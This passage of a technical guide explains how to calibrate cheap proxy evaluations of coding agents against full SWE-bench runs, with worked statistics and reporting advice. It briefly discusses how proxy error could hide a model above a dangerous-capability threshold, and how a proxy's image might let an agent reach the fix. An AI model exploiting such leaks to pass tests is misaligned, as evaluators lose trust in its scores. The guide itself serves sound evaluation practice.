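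Anthropic has used Verified itself as a safety checkpoint. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic describes running the 45 tasks that should take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold was an average above 22.5 solved tasks over ten trials, and the model solved 21.7. If two runs disagree on about 14% of tasks, the standard error of that average is

√(45 × 0.07 / 10) = 0.56 tasks,

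so the model was only about 1.4 standard errors below the threshold. A proxy could easily have hidden a model above it. Removing execution cost large models 7.1 points on average in the Dockerless study, which is 3.2 tasks out of 45. A model that really solved 25 tasks would have appeared to solve 21.8.

The practical stakes were low in this case because Anthropic already had stronger safeguards. It also reported its highest-scoring snapshot of the model, which is the cautious choice. But the checkpoint was itself a proxy for tasks of two to eight hours, and by Vals AI's count only three tasks in Verified take more than four hours.

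Some safety arguments depend on how models rank rather than on whether a score passes a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A proxy that lowered Sonnet 5's scores more than Mythos 5's could support the same conclusion even if it were false.

Even accurate scores stop being useful when they are close to the maximum. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

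### Choose what to remove

The best proxy removes only the part of the full evaluation that causes the problem. A lab that is short of money should run fewer tasks, and one that cannot use Docker should try Apptainer before giving up on executing code. Removing several parts at once makes it hard to tell which removal changed the score. If the lab in the example also replaced the tests with a verifier, it could not tell whether a low score came from the rollouts or the grading.

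Calibrating a proxy also costs money. Running five models on 100 tasks, with and without execution, takes 1,000 rollouts. PACE estimates a cost of $1.19 per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would bring the total to about $1,190, twice the cost of one full run of Verified. Building a proxy for a single model would therefore waste money, unless containers were unavailable for that model. A proxy pays off when a lab uses it many times. An extreme example is Terminal-Bench's Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks from many benchmarks. The evaluation used to select the candidates cost over $300,000, but running the finished set costs a few hundred dollars per agent.

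The lab should choose its prompt and limits using tasks outside the 100. The International Network warns that tuning on the data used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

The next step is a quick check that the gold patches pass every task and that an empty patch passes none. The empty patch is an especially useful test for a verifier. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark.

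### Score several models both ways

The closest published procedure is Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)*. Harbor converts benchmarks to a common format, and contributors must show that the conversion leaves scores unchanged. They run the same agent on the original and converted versions, with the same model version, prompt, tools and limits. They start with 5 to 10 tasks on each version, then do one full run of each, and finally three full runs of each. Contributors must fix crashes before interpreting the scores, so that a crashed run isn't mistaken for a low score.

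Harbor accepts a conversion if the range of scores on the converted benchmark overlaps the range on the original. This rule is easy to apply but not very sensitive. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and the conversion lowers them by 3 points, the ranges from three runs on each version would still overlap more than a third of the time. More runs make overlap more likely because they widen the ranges. A confidence interval for the average difference is a better test because it gets narrower with more runs.

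Harbor's own results for Verified show how closely two harnesses can agree when neither removes anything. Across five combinations of agent and model, the scores differed by 0 to 1.8 points, though some of these comparisons tested an earlier conversion that Harbor's version builds on. The largest difference was for GPT-5 mini, which scored 56.3% officially and averaged 54.5% ± 0.7 over three Harbor runs. If the 0.7 is the standard error that the guide requires, none of the three runs can have reached 56.3%, so this comparison fails the overlap rule. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the official score appears to come from a single run, and a single run falls outside the range of three others half the time by chance.

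A proxy's score can differ from the full run's, as long as the lab knows by how much. The calibration models should cover the range of scores the lab expects, and include close relatives of the new model as well as models with different training. Some full-run results may already exist. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, can download task-by-task results from SWE-bench's official leaderboard and calculate an older system's score on any subset. Reusing these results saves money only if the lab can run its proxy with the same scaffold and limits.

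### Compare the verdicts task by task

For each calibration model, the lab counts how often the proxy and the full run agree. Model E's results are:

| Model E | Passes in the full run | Fails in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under the proxy | 60 | 2 |
| Fails under the proxy | 12 | 26 |

E solves 60 + 12 = 72 tasks in the full run and 60 + 2 = 62 under the proxy, so it loses 10 points. The other four models get the same treatment:

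| Model | Both pass | Full run only | Proxy only | Neither | Full score | Proxy score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 10 | 4 | 52 | 44 | 38 | 6 |
| B | 45 | 11 | 3 | 41 | 56 | 48 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 16 | 3 | 31 | 66 | 53 | 13 |
| D | 55 | 7 | 4 | 34 | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| E | 60 | 12 | 2 | 26 | 72 | 62 | 10 |

The average loss is (6 + 8 + 13 + 3 + 10) / 5 = 8 points. The spread between models is the standard deviation of the five losses:

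s = √((2² + 0² + 5² + 5² + 2²) / 4) = √14.5 = 3.8 points

Chance could account for most of this spread, because with 100 tasks each loss has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The lab would need more tasks or repeated runs to tell whether C depends more on execution than D does.

The proxy and the full run disagree on 72 of the 500 verdicts, about as often as two full runs might. But chance should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, and 56 tasks pass only in the full run while 16 pass only under the proxy. Harbor also treats a lopsided split as a sign of a systematic cause. Someone should read the proxy rollouts for those 16 tasks, in case the proxy's image gave the agent access to the fix.

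The proxy puts nine of the ten pairs of models in the right order, and the rank correlation is 0.9. It reverses only the closest pair, C and D. C scores 4 points higher than D in the full run but 6 points lower under the proxy. The high correlation comes mainly from pairs that are far apart, so it is little help in comparing two similar models such as E and F.

### Predict a model left out of the fit

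The simplest correction adds the average loss to a new model's proxy score. To test it fairly, the lab leaves out one model at a time and calculates the average from the other four:

| Left out | Average loss of the others | Predicted full score | Actual full score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.50 | 46.50 | 44 | +2.50 |
| B | 8.00 | 56.00 | 56 | 0 |
| C | 6.75 | 59.75 | 66 | −6.25 |
| D | 9.25 | 68.25 | 62 | +6.25 |
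| E | 7.50 | 69.50 | 72 | −2.50 |

The proxy's predictions are off by 3.5 points on average. Predicting each model's full score as the average of the other four models' full scores would be off by 10 points, so the proxy adds information.

The result can look better than it should if related models stay in the fit. Suppose A and D come from the same developer. With both left out, the average loss of B, C and E is 10.3 points, and the predictions for A and D are 4.3 and 7.3 points too high, which raises their average error from 4.4 points to 5.8. The higher figure is a fairer guide to the proxy's error on a model from a new developer.

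A constant correction suits environment-free rollouts because their losses don't follow a clear pattern across scores. A verifier's scores need the formula for grader error instead.

### The sixth model

F scores 66 under the proxy, 4 points more than E. Its predicted score in a full run on the same 100 tasks is 66 + 8 = 74. The standard error of this prediction includes both the spread between models and the uncertainty of an average based on only five:

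3.8 × √(1 + 1/5) = 4.2 points

With five models, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual 1.96. That is 11.6 points, so F's full score could be anywhere from about 62 to 86. E's full score is 72. The predicted gain is therefore

74 − 72 = 2 points, give or take 11.6,

and the lab cannot claim that F fixes more bugs.

F would have needed a proxy score of 76 to put the whole interval above E's 72. The narrower claim that F beats E *without running code* is also weakly supported. If F solves nine tasks that E fails, and E solves five that F fails, the 4-point gain has a standard error of 3.7 points.

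The same result could be good enough for a different decision. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that F is better than E on these tasks, which may justify continuing to train F. But the lab cannot rule out that F crosses a safety threshold of 75. The raw score of 66 and the corrected score of 74 are both below the threshold, but the interval extends to 86.

The lab could settle the comparison by renting suitable machines and running both models in full on all 500 tasks. It already has 100 results for E, so this would take 900 more rollouts, or about $1,070 at the same price per task. If the two models disagreed on 14% of tasks, the standard error would fall to 1.7 points, and a true gain of 4 points would probably show up.

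### When to calibrate again

The interval assumes that F resembles the five calibration models, but F's proxy score is higher than any of theirs. A score outside the calibration range is a reason to repeat the procedure, and so is a new model family, because its developer may have trained it to work differently.

Even within a model family, a new training method can change the loss. Practice with environments increased it in Zeng and colleagues' tests, for example. A lab that switched methods would therefore be comparing models with different losses.

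A constant correction doesn't work near the maximum score. If the correction adds 8 points, a model that scores 95 under the proxy would have a predicted full score of 103 out of 100. Long before that point, the few remaining failures may come from faulty tests, and the lab needs harder tasks.

If the harness's images, scaffold, limits or internet access change, the lab also needs to repeat at least part of the calibration. It can rerun one or two calibration models to see whether their losses change. It can also do a full run on the 100 tasks once every few new models. If a score falls outside its predicted interval, the old calibration no longer applies.

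### What to report

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found that none met all their standards for reporting. They ask for statistical significance, comparisons with baselines, and an estimate of how much any known flaw affects the results. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance that covers agents and devotes one of its three parts to analysis and reporting.

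The table below lists what a reader needs to know to interpret a SWE-bench score, with entries for CAIS's Terminus-2 runs on Pro. CAIS documents its setup better than most evaluators, but its report still has gaps.

| Item | What CAIS reports | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used and left out | All 731 public tasks | – |
| Model and settings | Model names, and the reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 | Exact model versions, effort for the Claude models |
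| Scaffold and version | Terminus-2, run in Harbor | Version numbers |
| Turn, cost and time limits | 100 minutes for the agent and 100 for the tests | Turn and cost limits, or a statement that there were none |
| Hardware | 8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task | Whether the memory was a guarantee, a hard limit or both |
| Network access | Five GitHub addresses blocked | – |
| History access | One commit, with the original history restored for grading | – |
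| Grader | The benchmark's tests, through CAIS's own copy of the dataset | Version of the dataset |
| Attempts per task | – | Number of attempts |
| Interval | – | Any measure of uncertainty |

A reader can fill in part of the last row. If CAIS made one attempt per task, sampling error alone gives Claude Opus 4.6's score of 56.7% a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points, which includes Anthropic's own figure of 53.4%. The missing turn limit is harder to work around, because looser limits have raised some models' Pro scores by 10 points or more.

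A developer who publishes a proxy score should also report what they removed from the full harness, which models they used for calibration, the average loss and its spread across those models, and the prediction error on models left out of the fit. For the invented example, the lab could write: "F solved 66 of 100 random Verified tasks without running code, with one attempt each. Five other models scored 8 points lower on average in this setting than in a full run, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. We predict that F would solve 74% of these tasks in a full run, with a 95% interval of 62% to 86%." The lab should also publish the list of tasks and the result for each one, so that anyone with a full run of another model can add it to the calibration.
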